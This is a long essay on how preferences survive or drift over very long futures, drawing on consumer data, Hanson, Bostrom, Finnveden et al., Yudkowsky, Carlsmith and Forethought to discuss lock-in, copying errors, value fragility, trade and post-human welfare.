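American shopping records offer some evidence of what people do when it becomes easier to get exactly what they want. In *The Rise of Niche Consumption* (2019), the economists Brent Neiman and Joseph Vavra studied almost 700 million transactions for groceries and other household goods, recorded by about 170,000 households between 2004 and 2016.

Neiman and Vavra measured how concentrated spending was within product groups such as coffee. They used the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares of spending. A household that divides its coffee money equally between two products scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and one that buys a single product scores 1. Over the period, the average household's index rose, but the index for all households' pooled spending fell.

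For example, suppose four households each divide their spending equally between the same two coffees, so the household index and the pooled index are both 0.5. Then two new coffees appear, and each household settles on a different one of the four. The household index rises to 1 and the pooled index falls to 0.25. In a real case described in a column on the economics site VoxEU, the crisp brand Tostitos added "Scoops" and "Cantina" to its traditional line, and most households now buy mainly one of the three.

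The ratio of the household index to the pooled index rose in over 90% of product groups. The same pattern appeared within groups of similar income, age, education or race, so a widening gap between rich and poor, for example, does not explain it. Yeo (2022) compared households' shopping baskets pair by pair and also found that they became less alike between 2005 and 2019.

An early draft of the study, which Kling quotes in *Disaggregating the economy*, listed a growing difference in people's tastes among the possible causes. The later version attributes the trends mainly to a growing number of products. In its model, households rank products differently, but how much they like a product falls with its rank in the same way for every household. Each extra product a household buys takes some effort, so it buys only a few. When new products appear, some households find one they like better than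 anything they could buy before. The model matches the data only if the number of available products grew by about 4.5% a year.

Purchases of older products support this explanation. Among products that a household bought in two consecutive years, household concentration rose by only 5%, compared with 29% for all products, and pooled concentration rose instead of falling. If households had become fussier about products they already bought, the older products should have shown the trend more strongly. Product groups that added more products also tended to show larger increases in the ratio.

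So the study is better evidence that shops met existing tastes than that tastes changed, though it does not rule out some change. In the model, adding products would by itself slightly reduce household concentration, so something else must have raised it. Households may have come to prefer their favourites more strongly, or buying a variety of products may have become more trouble. Neiman and Vavra say they cannot fully separate such changes with their data.

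The results also don't suggest that shoppers had very specific tastes. In Neiman and Vavra's preferred calibration, the growing range of products was worth about 0.56% of spending a year to households, or about 7% over twelve years. Better matches between products and tastes accounted for 93% of this gain. Someone who found every coffee but one nearly worthless would have gained far more when that coffee arrived.

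### Strange values in rich societies

Abundance also lets people keep values that would once have ruined them. In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), Hanson says that our distant ancestors lived close to subsistence in separate, slowly changing societies, and that our distant descendants will too. People in such societies can't survive many mistakes. Today, wealth protects people who act on false beliefs or on values that don't help them survive or reproduce.

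First Things' *The Delusional Future of Free Association* quotes Hanson imagining how our descendants will remember us. They will note that we spent vast sums on medicine that did not make us healthier and education that did not make us more productive. He describes a shift from adaptive behaviour with mostly harmless delusions to "strange and dreamy unadaptive behavior".

However, an unadaptive taste need not be exact. A man who spends his fortune on parties instead of children may enjoy any party. Wealth makes both exact and easygoing tastes less dangerous, so Hanson's essay gives a reason to think that exact tastes could arise in a rich world without competition, but not that they would be more common than easygoing ones.

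Hanson does not expect the dream time to last, because some groups already have many more children than others. But he says that a few choices made during it could permanently change our descendants' options. If one of those choices created a singleton, that singleton might preserve values that could only have arisen when people were rich.

### Copying a preference a thousand times

A preference that doesn't affect its holder's share can still disappear if copying introduces errors. Suppose that a preference has n independent details, that each goes wrong with probability μ whenever a successor copies it, and that nobody corrects the errors. After T generations, the chance that every detail is intact is

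(1 − μ)^(nT) ≈ exp(−μnT).

Let μ be one in a million. A preference with 1,000 details then has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 generations intact, while a preference with 10 details has a 99% chance. The longer preference accumulates one error on average. About 37% of lineages have exactly one error, and the remaining 26% have more.

Error correction greatly reduces the chance that an error is passed on. Suppose each generation keeps three copies of the preference and follows the majority whenever they disagree about a detail. An error then gets through only if at least two copies are wrong about the same detail, which has a probability of about 3μ², or three in a trillion.

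| Generations | 10 details, one copy | 1,000 details, one copy | 1,000 details, three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 37% | 99.9997% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 0.005% | 99.997% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | effectively nil | 99.7% |

More copies reduce the risk further, and the number needed grows slowly. With five copies, an error gets through only if three fail together, which has a probability of about one in 10^17. Bostrom also mentions encrypting a copying machine's instructions, so that almost any random change would stop the machine from working instead of giving it a slightly different goal.

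These figures hold only if the copies fail independently. If a shared software fault corrupts any given detail in all three copies once in a billion copyings, the chance that all 1,000 details survive a million generations falls back to about 37%. Adding more copies with the same fault won't raise that chance, though using different software might.

Complexity makes a preference more vulnerable to copying errors than specificity does. The diamond maximiser's goal is very specific but has few details for errors to corrupt. Errors may also replace one exact preference with another, just as changing one digit of a telephone number can give the number of a different line. The agent that inherits the new preference will be just as particular about it. A population with drifting preferences could therefore contain as many agents with exact preferences as before, even though none of them wanted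 what their ancestors wanted.

### The case for preservation

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to preserve complicated values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Digital storage is the easiest part of the plan they describe. They use "lock-in" to mean an event after which far fewer outcomes remain likely.

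Writing preserves too little for this purpose. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that new technology has created. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be an emulation of a human brain, or an AI that had discussed unusual cases at length with the founders of an institution. If copies were kept in many places, some would survive any local disaster.

But a mind has to learn about the world to act in it, and what it learns may change what it wants, even if its data is never miscopied. Its goals may also depend on concepts whose meaning shifts. For example, an institution told to protect villages might not know what to do once everybody lived in a simulation.

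Finnveden and colleagues suggest several remedies. The institution could frequently reset its AI workers to a tested state. For difficult decisions, it could start fresh copies of the original mind, explain the situation to each in a different order, and compare their answers. If an argument always made the copies disagree, the institution could keep it from its other systems. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophy and technological progress. Bostrom suggests a gentler arrangement, which he calls a safety pact. An agent about to change itself gives trusted others, or an earlier copy of itself, the power to reverse the change if they think its earlier self would have objected.

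Comparing each generation with the original is important because small, popular changes can add up. Suppose that every generation deliberately replaces a random 1% of its values, with the approval of everyone alive. Each generation shares 99% of its parents' values, but after 500 generations less than 1% of the original values remain (0.99^500 ≈ 0.007), even though no generation chose to replace nearly all of them.

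Past institutions were much less stable. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spain and its local allies conquered it, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Finnveden and colleagues think the causes of this instability could be removed. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and loyal AI soldiers and officials would not join a coup or grow old. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that without ageing, the average dictator would have held power only four years longer.

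Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution is possible, but do not say that anyone is likely to build one. They are more confident that data would stay intact than that AI systems would stay loyal. Setting aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

### The case for drift

Hanson thinks that modern societies are already drifting. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a talk he gave in 2024, reports his view that selection between species does more to produce well-adapted creatures than selection within them, and that the same is true of cultures. A peasant culture whose customs led to famine or defeat used to disappear, and its neighbours' customs replaced its own. Over the past few centuries, hundreds of thousands of these cultures have merged into a few hundred national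 ones, and then largely into a single elite culture. Famine and war now rarely destroy a culture, so customs change with little test of whether the whole society can thrive with them.

Americans' choices of crisps and coffee grew further apart during the same years in which, according to Hanson, the world's ways of life were growing more alike. An agent that wants a society with particular laws, music and ways of raising children cannot buy one in a shop, and it has fewer examples to choose from as societies become more alike.

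Hanson's argument is about fitness, however. When couples have two children instead of eight, their culture may become less fit, but they may be getting what they want. Activists have also promoted many recent changes, which count as value drift only to the extent that nobody chose where they would lead.

In his published talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Millidge similarly doubts the common hope that agents would use slack, the freedom they have when competition is weak, to pursue what they really value. He argues that slack tends to produce random drift, because most ways of moving away from an optimum are bad, and that the results are strange things we don't value either.

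His reasoning fits a species that nobody is steering better than it fits owners who can check each successor's values against a record. Under competition, an agent that spent a tenth of its income on such checks would fall behind, but an owner with a secure share could keep doing them forever. Slack therefore removes the pressure that kept values in place, but it also gives owners the resources to preserve them deliberately. Which effect matters more depends on what the owners want.

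### Keeping, simplifying or refining a taste

Suppose an owner wants one exact village, which would take 1,000 units of resources to build, but could use 1 unit to alter its own mind so that any village would delight it. If it cares about the village itself, it should refuse, because the altered owner would never build that village, and its delight would have no value by the owner's present standards. If the owner mainly wants to be content, it should accept, because the alteration takes far fewer resources. Many people want both, and might keep a few specific preferences they care about while getting rid of those that only cause them trouble.

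Parents may choose different traits for their children than for themselves. A couple who could choose their child's character might leave out their own weakness for fudge and add a stronger appetite for work. If every generation did this, tastes could change quickly without any copying errors.

Other owners would refine their tastes. Someone who already has good food, music and company chooses mostly between excellent options that differ slightly. In the bin model, choices that come up more often justify finer discrimination, so a rich owner might notice differences that its ancestors would have missed. This would raise its resolution, but its preferences would become more specific only if it also stopped enjoying the second best.

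Judging by history, groups will go to some trouble to preserve their values, even when they neglect other long-term aims. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson asks why nations, firms and religions don't save more for the distant future. Returns on investment have long exceeded economic growth, so a patient organisation could have bought a lot of future influence cheaply. He suspects that cultures have not found people they can trust with long plans or large reserves. But religions and ideologies do spend heavily on teaching the young and keeping converts. If they had reliable AI trustees, they might also save for the distant future.

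Finnveden and colleagues add that if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually end up in one. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% within 1,000 years and 99.995% within 10,000. This process may favour exact preferences, because an agent that has them would regard nearly any change as a disaster and so has more reason to guard against it. An agent with looser preferences might let its successors' preferences drift, and some of those successors could acquire exact preferences and begin to guard them.

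Suppose that in each generation 0.1% of easygoing lineages turn exact in this way, and that no exact lineage ever turns back. After 1,000 generations, only 37% of the original easygoing lineages would still be easygoing. This example assumes that exact tastes arise at all and that easygoing agents care little whether their successors stay easygoing. Easygoing agents who care strongly about tolerance may protect it just as carefully. Still, the work of checking successors put exact agents at a disadvantage under competition, but without competition it could be why their preferences outlast others.

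### How competition could return

An alien civilisation might already be stronger than ours when the two meet, and Finnveden and colleagues consider this the most likely way for a locked-in society to fail. A singleton that had spent a million years enjoying its chapels could meet rivals who had spent that time preparing for war. It could prepare too, but it would then have to devote resources to defence as if competition had never stopped.

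Competition could also return from within. In *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson says our civilisation will probably fall and that descendants of groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, religious communities with large families, may build its successors. A group that makes up one person in a thousand and grows 3% a year faster than everyone else becomes half the population in about 230 years. If property is secure and the group owns little, its members will be numerous but poor. But if each adult has a vote, they can elect a government that redistributes the property. To keep shares stable, a singleton would have to protect its constitution from large majorities or limit how fast any group could grow.

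Bostrom points out that some people today would gladly copy themselves as often as possible, so a singleton can't rely on preventing such agents from arising. It would have to keep adjusting taxes and laws to stop them from taking over. It could leave harmless ones alone and even benefit from their work.

Colonies pose a harder problem, because a government can't supervise settlers who are thousands of light-years away. Bostrom's solution is to send only settlers who fundamentally want to obey the government's basic laws, and to make one of those laws a duty to check their own successors ever more strictly. The checks need to tighten because even a small constant risk accumulates. If each generation has a 0.01% chance of producing rebels, there is a 63% chance of a rebellion within 10,000 generations. If the chance starts at 1% but halves every generation, the total chance of a rebellion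 stays below 2% forever.

Rebels who valued growth above everything would bring back selection against costly tastes, however long a singleton had protected them before.

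## How much is lost when successors want something slightly different

Competition, drift and deliberate choice could each leave the future to agents whose preferences only partly match ours. Digital workers might still value friendship but no longer value leisure. The owner of a secure estate might want the same village its ancestors wanted, but without the music. How much would be lost by our own values, which may not be the right standard?

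Suppose we value two goods equally, say knowledge and friendship, and our successors divide all their resources between them. Let x be the share that goes to knowledge. If the goods simply add up, the result is worth

x + (1 − x) = 1

whatever the division. If each good is worth little without the other, the square root of their product is a better measure. As a fraction of its highest possible value, this is

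2√(x(1 − x)).

In an intermediate case, each good brings diminishing returns but is still worth having alone. The total value might then be (√x + √(1 − x))/√2.

| Division of resources | Goods add up | Diminishing returns | Each needs the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 75/25 | 100% | 97% | 87% |
| 90/10 | 100% | 89% | 60% |
| 99/1 | 100% | 77% | 20% |
| 100/0 | 100% | 71% | 0% |

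Even in the last column, small departures from an equal split do little harm. A 60/40 split keeps 98% of the value. Losses become serious when one good nearly disappears, and they are larger the more the other goods depended on it for their value. If a library loses its novels, people can still use its histories, but if nobody can read the language the books are written in, the whole collection loses its value.

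### When one omission ruins the rest

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that human values contain several goods of the second sort. He expects a future to hold almost nothing of worth unless the agents shaping it have inherited human values in detail. He fears a dull future, but would welcome a galactic civilisation whose pleasures and projects he could not understand.

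Yudkowsky imagines three minds that each lack one part of human value. The first has no sense of boredom, so it finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. The second cares about feelings but not about what they refer to. It feels as though it has made a great discovery or helped a friend, but it has done neither. The third makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky is unsure whether this third mind is possible, and he says only some omissions would do so much damage.

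A related essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would matter most. It adds that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these. This is in slight tension with the demand that successors inherit our values in detail. If three broad qualities could be enough for friendship, successors might get thousands of smaller details wrong and still produce much that we would value.

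Competition could preserve exploration as a means while removing the wish for novelty as an end. Some readers expect boredom to survive because an agent that never tries anything new will miss better ways of reaching its goals. Yudkowsky replies that such an agent needs to explore only as much as helps it reach those goals. If it tries each of 100 experiences ten times and then repeats the best one, it spends 0.1% of a million turns exploring.

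The researcher Katja Grace questions whether omissions of the kind Yudkowsky describes are likely. Carlsmith quotes her comparison with human faces, which are also "fragile" in that a face without a nose looks badly wrong. But programs that learn to generate faces from examples almost never leave out the nose. Grace argues that fragility matters only if the process that produces successors tends to make the damaging kind of error.

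Random copying errors would mostly be harmless if few details were essential. Suppose a preference has 1,000 details and losing any one of three would ruin it. Ten random errors would then have about a 3% chance of hitting one of those three. But selection doesn't remove details at random. If consciousness or leisure takes resources that rivals could put into growth, as in Bostrom's scenarios, competition would remove the features that Yudkowsky most wants to keep. Grace's comparison is therefore more reassuring about drift, or about machines that learn from human examples, than about a long period of intense competition.

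Other critics complain that calling an outcome "fragile" is incomplete without specifying what change it is sensitive to and what happens after that change. An error in the aims of an all-powerful agent that pursues them without limit could be fatal, but the same error might do little harm in an agent that other people can correct or that holds a small share of the world.

### Whether other people would do better

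Yudkowsky wants human values to guide the future, but humans differ in their values too. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks whether Yudkowsky's argument would also count against most humans.

This argument is called extremal Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Two sets of values may agree closely about familiar choices because both developed from them. An agent with enormous power looks far beyond those choices for the outcome that scores highest by its own values. If the two sets of values no longer agree there, that outcome will be no better by the other set than one picked at random.

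Suppose a successor adds up knowledge and friendship, counting each unit of knowledge as 0.51 and each unit of friendship as 0.49. If it has full control, it will put everything into knowledge, because each unit counts for slightly more. If we need both goods, that leaves us with nothing of value. A successor that uses the same weights but, like us, finds each good nearly worthless without the other will divide its resources 51/49, and we keep 99.98% of the value. The weights are the same in both cases, so the damage depends on how the successor combines the goods and how much power it has.

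Carlsmith gives several examples of human disagreements that might grow in this way. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with a simulated life inside a machine. With unlimited power, classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, might fill the universe with happy beings, while negative utilitarians, who want above all to end suffering, might remove all life from it. Even two classical utilitarians could settle on slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure and regard each other's universe as a waste. Egoists differ simply because each wants good things for himself.

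Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, gives reasons to doubt that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. People with very different outlooks agree today on health, wealth and freedom largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of them, people will turn to what they want for its own sake, where they agree less. They have also done little moral reflection so far, so their views may have had little chance to diverge. Similarly, two walkers who set out from the same spot are still close together after 10 metres, whatever their directions, but even a one-degree difference puts them about 2.8 kilometres apart after 100 miles. Real reflection may not follow straight lines, though, and good arguments could bring people back together.

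Carlsmith does not take this suspicion to its extreme, where each person would trust only their present self because reading a book or falling in love might change their values slightly. He thinks a great many people would do much better with the universe than a machine that wanted only paperclips, and he notes that the argument leaves it too unclear when and why agreement breaks down. Much of the danger, in his view, comes from imagining one agent with unlimited power. Humans have never had identical values, and they live together partly because no one person can impose their values on the rest.

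A reader of his essay adds that if powerful strangers with different values were always bad for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too. It doesn't seem to be, because strangers also invent things and trade. But a balance of power doesn't determine what the powerful want. Carlsmith points out that a world of many competing machines, some making staples and others thumbtacks, might be only slightly better than a world with a single such machine.

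### Fussy and easygoing views

How much of the best possible future we would lose also depends on how demanding our own values are. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the value of a future by comparing it with gambles. They assign 0 to extinction and 1 to a best feasible future, meaning one as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go. A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a 50% chance of a best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction, and they call any future worth more than that "mostly great".

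A moral view is fussy if few achievable futures come close to the best by its standard, and easygoing if many do. As a rough test, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how likely a mostly-great future would be if nobody tried harder than people do today to bring about the very best outcomes. If the probability is less than, say, 1%, the view is fussy.

One of their examples is a future with a hundred billion people who are happy, free and at peace, on an Earth restored to nature. By some standards, this future could still have only a small fraction of the value of the best one possible. It might be far too small, or it might mistreat digital minds. People might also fill it with blissful beings who have no friendships or knowledge, which would be a loss if those matter as much as bliss. The people living there might have no complaints, so nothing would prompt them to fix these problems.

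Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be a product of several such factors, so a low score on one lowers the whole product. In their toy model, each factor takes a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. With five factors, an excellent future, at the 99.9th percentile, scores about 0.48, while the average future scores only 0.03. About 1.6% of futures reach half the excellent score. If value were instead the average of the five factors, about 69% would reach half of that model's excellent score. Nearly all the difference comes from multiplying, so the model illustrates fussiness but gives little independent evidence for it. Real factors may also be correlated, since a society wise enough to treat digital minds well may be more likely to get other things right.

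They also have an argument that doesn't rely on multiplication. It starts with unbounded views, on which there is no limit to how much value a world can contain. They think the most plausible of these are linear, meaning that the most value agents can achieve grows in proportion to their resources. Our descendants could affect about 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible.

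The resources must also go to nearly the best use. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a few uses to be far better than the rest, just as a few cities are far larger than most. They cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as the next. Such memories are weak evidence about what very different minds could feel, but the argument requires only that the best uses be much better than ordinary ones.

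Linear views imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed happy and peaceful solar system. Many people find that absurd and conclude that value must have an upper limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most views with such a limit are still fussy.

Suppose first that the limit applies to the whole universe. If the universe contains a vast number of other civilisations, ours can change the total only slightly. A curve is almost straight over a very short stretch, so the value of our contribution grows almost linearly with its size.

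The limit might instead apply to the difference that humanity makes, and be low enough that one happy solar system would get us half of the maximum value. If the view adds up goods and bads separately and treats them symmetrically, one solar system's worth of misery would do as much harm as one happy solar system does good. The total could then not exceed half of the maximum, even if every other star supported wonderful lives. With 100 billion stars in each of 20 billion galaxies, the miserable solar system would be one in two billion trillion.

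A view can still be easygoing if it subtracts the bads from the goods before applying the limit. But on such a view, a universe with a million galaxies of misery, a million happy galaxies that exactly offset them and one extra happy solar system would be mostly great. Without that solar system, it would be no better than extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this hard to believe. They add that such a view may favour extinction if the harm from bad futures has no comparable limit.

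They admit that their conclusion is counterintuitive. It implies, for example, that we should often prefer a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to a guaranteed future that seems wonderful. Someone who trusts their intuition more than the theory could reasonably reject one of the steps in the argument. The survey of views also shows that few kinds of view are easygoing, but many people could still hold one.

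Uncertainty between views doesn't clearly favour the easygoing ones. Suppose someone gives equal credence to three views on which a happy solar system scores 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. Averaging these to get an easygoing score of about 0.53 assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Astronomers realised around the 1920s that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On this method, the discovery would have cut the unbounded view's influence on choices of a known size by the same factor, even though size matters most on that view. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think unbounded views should carry more weight than the simple average gives them.

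Other objections concern what fussiness implies. A future worth one part in 100,000 of the best might still be much happier than the world today, so a large loss relative to the ideal need not be a tragedy for anyone. One reader of the essays accepts that most views are fussy but would rather keep improving society than aim for a narrow range of outcomes that society will probably miss. The two aims may conflict, because the nearest improvement sometimes leads away from the best outcome.

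### Exact tastes and exacting standards

How fussy we are is separate from how specific our successors' preferences are. Successors could insist on one exact kind of village, and we might be delighted with it because we like almost any village. Or they could be content with anything, while we considered nearly everything they built a waste.

Suppose there are a thousand kinds of society and a thousand planets. Successors with specific preferences choose one kind and build it everywhere, while easygoing successors build a different kind on each planet. If we would welcome 900 of the kinds, and the first group's choice has nothing to do with our tastes, there is a 90% chance that we would welcome the society it builds on every planet, while the second group is certain to build societies we would welcome on 900 planets.

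If only one kind has any value for us, the first group gives us a 0.1% chance of everything, and the second gives us one good planet for certain. These are equally good if value is linear in the number of good planets. If one good planet would already give us most of what we want, the second, easygoing group is far better. The loss we should expect therefore depends mainly on how demanding we are and how closely our successors' tastes match ours, while more specific tastes make the outcome less certain.

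Real successors would inherit something from us, so they would not choose at random. Inheritance helps most if it preserves the qualities that the others depend on. A successor that kept only our taste for one style of roof would share a very specific preference with us, but we would still lose nearly everything else.

### What trade can rescue

One writer, who expects patient people with altruistic aims to gain influence over time, guesses that a mixture of humanity's long-term interests would be worse by a factor of perhaps 10, and probably not 1,000, judged by his own values. He finds that when people think about the distant future, they mostly express moral preferences he can sympathise with. Many favour their own nation or family, but he thinks wanting one group to flourish is not so different from wanting people in general to flourish. He admits that he draws mostly on academics and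 intellectuals, and he assumes that the different groups bargain successfully.

MacAskill's published estimates have also become more optimistic. According to Forethought, he once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He later moved closer to 10%, then settled on 5–10%. The 5–10% figure covers more than disagreement among humans, so it doesn't confirm the factor of 10, but both estimates are well above zero.

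Bargaining can give a group much more than its share of resources would buy directly. Forethought imagines a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He owns a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, yet he may get most of the coins, because few other people want them as much. Similarly, people with common-sense values might take the Milky Way and leave every other galaxy to people who want as much happiness as possible, which would give each group almost everything it cares about.

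Groups can also share the same resources. Suppose one group cares only about bliss, another cares only about wisdom, and each controls half of the world. If they work separately, each gets 50% of what it would get by controlling the whole world. If they can instead create beings who are both blissful and wise, and each group considers these beings 80% as good as its own ideal, both do better by filling the whole world with them.

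Such compromises become harder to find when both aims are linear and very particular. If the best use of resources by one standard is nearly worthless by the other, a mixture may be worth less than 50% to either side. Caring about the same subject doesn't necessarily help. In Forethought's example, two people both think worship is supremely important but worship different gods, and each may have more to gain from a deal with an environmentalist than with the other. As Millidge noted, machines with one aim each may also have little to trade, such as when one wants only paperclips and the other only staplers.

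Single-minded agents can still trade. Suppose two agents each own half of the world's iron and half of its carbon. If one wants paperclips and the other wants diamonds, they can swap, and each ends up with twice as much of the material it needs. If the other wants staplers instead, both need the iron and neither gains by swapping. Agents may also differ in which places they prefer, how soon they want results and how much risk they will accept.

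Exact preferences by themselves are therefore a smaller obstacle to trade than insatiable ones. The investor who wanted a single perfect village might give up the rest of its galaxy in return for a guarantee that nobody will disturb the village, but its more ambitious rival wants to use the whole galaxy. Competition in a growing economy favours the more ambitious investor, so it could leave us with successors who have less reason to trade, even if it doesn't make their preferences more exact.

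Much would then depend on how many resources people with our values already held. Forethought's rough guess is that, if the right view is linear and one person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences, such people might make up about one in 100 of those with linear preferences of any kind. With no useful trades among people with linear preferences, each group would get roughly what its own resources could buy.

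Bargaining also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he hands over resources. Suppose that resources used to carry out threats do 100 times as much harm as the same resources would otherwise do good. If 1% of all resources are used this way, the harm outweighs the good done by the other 99%. Forethought thinks preventing such threats is worth a serious effort, but is not sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them.

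Trade needs other conditions too. Someone must be able to enforce the agreements, which Hanson's settlers could not do across interstellar distances. If only a few people hold power, they may not include anyone with the values that matter. A majority can also ban something that a minority values above all else, even if the majority cares little about it. The timing of a bargain matters as well. People who are still poor may settle for comfort and security and leave distant galaxies to others. Once they have all the comfort they can use, they may want the galaxies too.

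## Whether post-human satisfactions count

So far we have judged the worth of a future by our own values. Post-humans, successors of present humans with minds very different from ours, might be delighted with a future that we would call a waste. Their delight could make up for the waste, or it could matter less the more their minds differ from ours.

*Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?*, an essay posted on a forum for effective altruists, suggests that many post-humans would have no moral value, positive or negative. A wireheader gets its pleasure from direct stimulation of the brain's reward system, and a paperclipper is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

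### A switch labelled "pleasure"

The essay argues that it's hard to tell whether a very strange mind is happy, because we can't trust its reports of how it feels and it may have no brain chemistry to compare with ours. Some people would therefore call it happy whenever it satisfies its reward function, the measure of success that guides its behaviour. By that test a paperclipper is happy while it makes paperclips, yet few people would think a universe full of paperclips wonderful. The essay's simpler example is an electrical switch with one position labelled "pleasure" and the other "pain". If flicking the switch to "pleasure" does no good, satisfying a reward function can't be enough to create value.

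The essay therefore takes human experience as the standard, and values other experiences to the extent that they resemble it. The author fears that selection would make post-humans less like people and more like paperclippers, which on this view is a danger even if they are contented. Some of the technological steps on the way would also be irreversible. The author still wants humanity to survive, but finds the moral case for its survival less overwhelming than before.

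The switch example supports a weaker conclusion than this. The switch doesn't resemble us, but it also has no consciousness, no memory and no idea of what "pleasure" means, and any of these gaps could explain why its position doesn't matter. A mind unlike ours that had all three would better test whether resemblance counts.

A commenter on the essay reverses the case by imagining a species that has never known love, friendship, humour or the enjoyment of food. If someone invented one of these, many of the species' members might dismiss it as worthless. Aliens could dismiss all our joys on the same grounds. The commenter is convinced the aliens would be wrong, and concludes that this way of thinking leads to mistakes.

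The author accepts the parallel but denies that there is a mistake. In the author's view, humour happens to be valuable to humans, and a world in which it wasn't would be acceptable. The aliens would disagree with our values, but nobody could show that they were objectively wrong. The commenter then asks about aliens who see nothing bad in the torture of humans because they have no such experiences. This case is harder for the author, because a rule that discounts joys for being strange must also discount agonies for the same reason.

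The commenter does accept resemblance as evidence. Rats that receive rewarding brain stimulation act as if they want more of it, and their brain activity is similar to that of a happy human, so we can infer that they enjoy it even though we have never been rats. Suppose someone gives a strange mind a tenth of the weight of a human mind because it has only a 10% chance of feeling anything. Proof that it feels as much as we do should then raise its weight to that of a human mind. The same proof might change nothing if the lower weight was given because the mind is only a tenth as similar to ours.

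### Contentment, wants and goods

Suppose that selection, drift or a designer has filled the galaxies with beings who want only to see floor tiles laid in a single spiral pattern. They always get it and are content. Any other pattern would mean nothing to them. Whether their lives go well depends on what makes a life go well, and philosophers have three main kinds of answer.

Hedonists say that only pleasant and unpleasant experience counts, so they value the tile lovers' contentment as much as equally intense human contentment, however odd its cause. The tile lovers' contentment might be far more intense, because a designer could leave out the limits that evolution placed on ours. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that evolution limits human pleasure through hunger, boredom and tolerance. It may also have made pain stronger than pleasure, because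 a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of breeding, while no single meal improves them nearly as much.

Exactness matters to a hedonist only through how the beings feel when something goes wrong. Suppose a day is worth 1 to a tile lover if the pattern is right and −50 if a tile is misplaced. If mistakes spoil 1% of days, the average day is worth 0.49, but if they spoil 2%, it is worth −0.02. The same increase in mistakes would hardly affect beings who liked most patterns.

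On the second view, a being's life goes well when its preferences are satisfied, whether or not it feels anything, so a paperclipper's satisfied preferences would count. Shulman and Bostrom note that a digital mind could have preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as that at least fourteen stars exist or somebody presses a particular red button at least once. A universe of such minds would contain a huge number of satisfied preferences, and satisfying them would take almost no resources.

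Many philosophers avoid this result by adding conditions. Some exclude "unreasonable" preferences, such as an obsessive wish to count every blade of grass on the lawns of Princeton. A preference for the spiral looks much like that wish, but so does a stamp collector's love of a misprint. A rule strict enough to exclude the tile lovers might also exclude a good deal of what humans care about. Other philosophers require that agents endorse their own preferences or feel joy when they satisfy them, but the tile lovers could easily meet those conditions.

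The third view says that a life goes well if it contains certain goods, such as knowledge, achievement, friendship, moral virtue and the appreciation of beauty. A being's own approval isn't enough. If the tile lovers do nothing but gaze at the floor, their lives go badly on this view. But an exact aim can demand a great deal. Shulman and Bostrom describe an account on which the best achievements come from plans that divide into ever more intricate smaller plans. If the spiral covers a planet and takes 10,000 years of shared design work, the tile lovers might have achievement, knowledge and close friendships, all because of one very specific preference. On an Aristotelian version of the view, a being flourishes by fulfilling its nature, and a designer might give a mind tile-laying as its nature.

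### If moral truths do not depend on us

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes or wants, and anti-realists deny this. The wireheaders essay was written by an anti-realist who can't imagine what evidence for realism would look like. The commenter is harder to classify. They don't expect every sufficiently intelligent mind to discover a moral law, and they admit that a species devoted to torturing children could have a consistent morality. But they are as sure that some experiences are better than others as they are of many mathematical axioms.

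Neither of them works out what each combination of views implies for beings like the tile lovers, and neither do Shulman and Bostrom, so the verdicts in the table are inferences. "Good" means better than an empty universe, "neutral" means no better than one, and "a loss" means the same resources could have supported something much better.

| What makes a life go well | Moral truths are independent of us | There are no such truths, only what we would value on reflection |
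|---|---|---|
| Pleasant experience | Good, and a loss only if other minds would have felt much better | Good if we value pleasure wherever it occurs; neutral if we value only pleasure like ours |
| Satisfied preferences | Good, even if the beings felt nothing; neutral if odd preferences don't count | Good if we want others to get what they want, whatever it is; neutral if we care only about some wants |
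| A list of goods | A loss if they only gaze at the floor, though perhaps still slightly good; good if the work brings knowledge and friendship | The same, but judged by the goods on our own list |

If realism about value is true, our dislike of the spiral is irrelevant. Our list of goods could also be wrong, and the tile lovers might have some good that no human has thought of.

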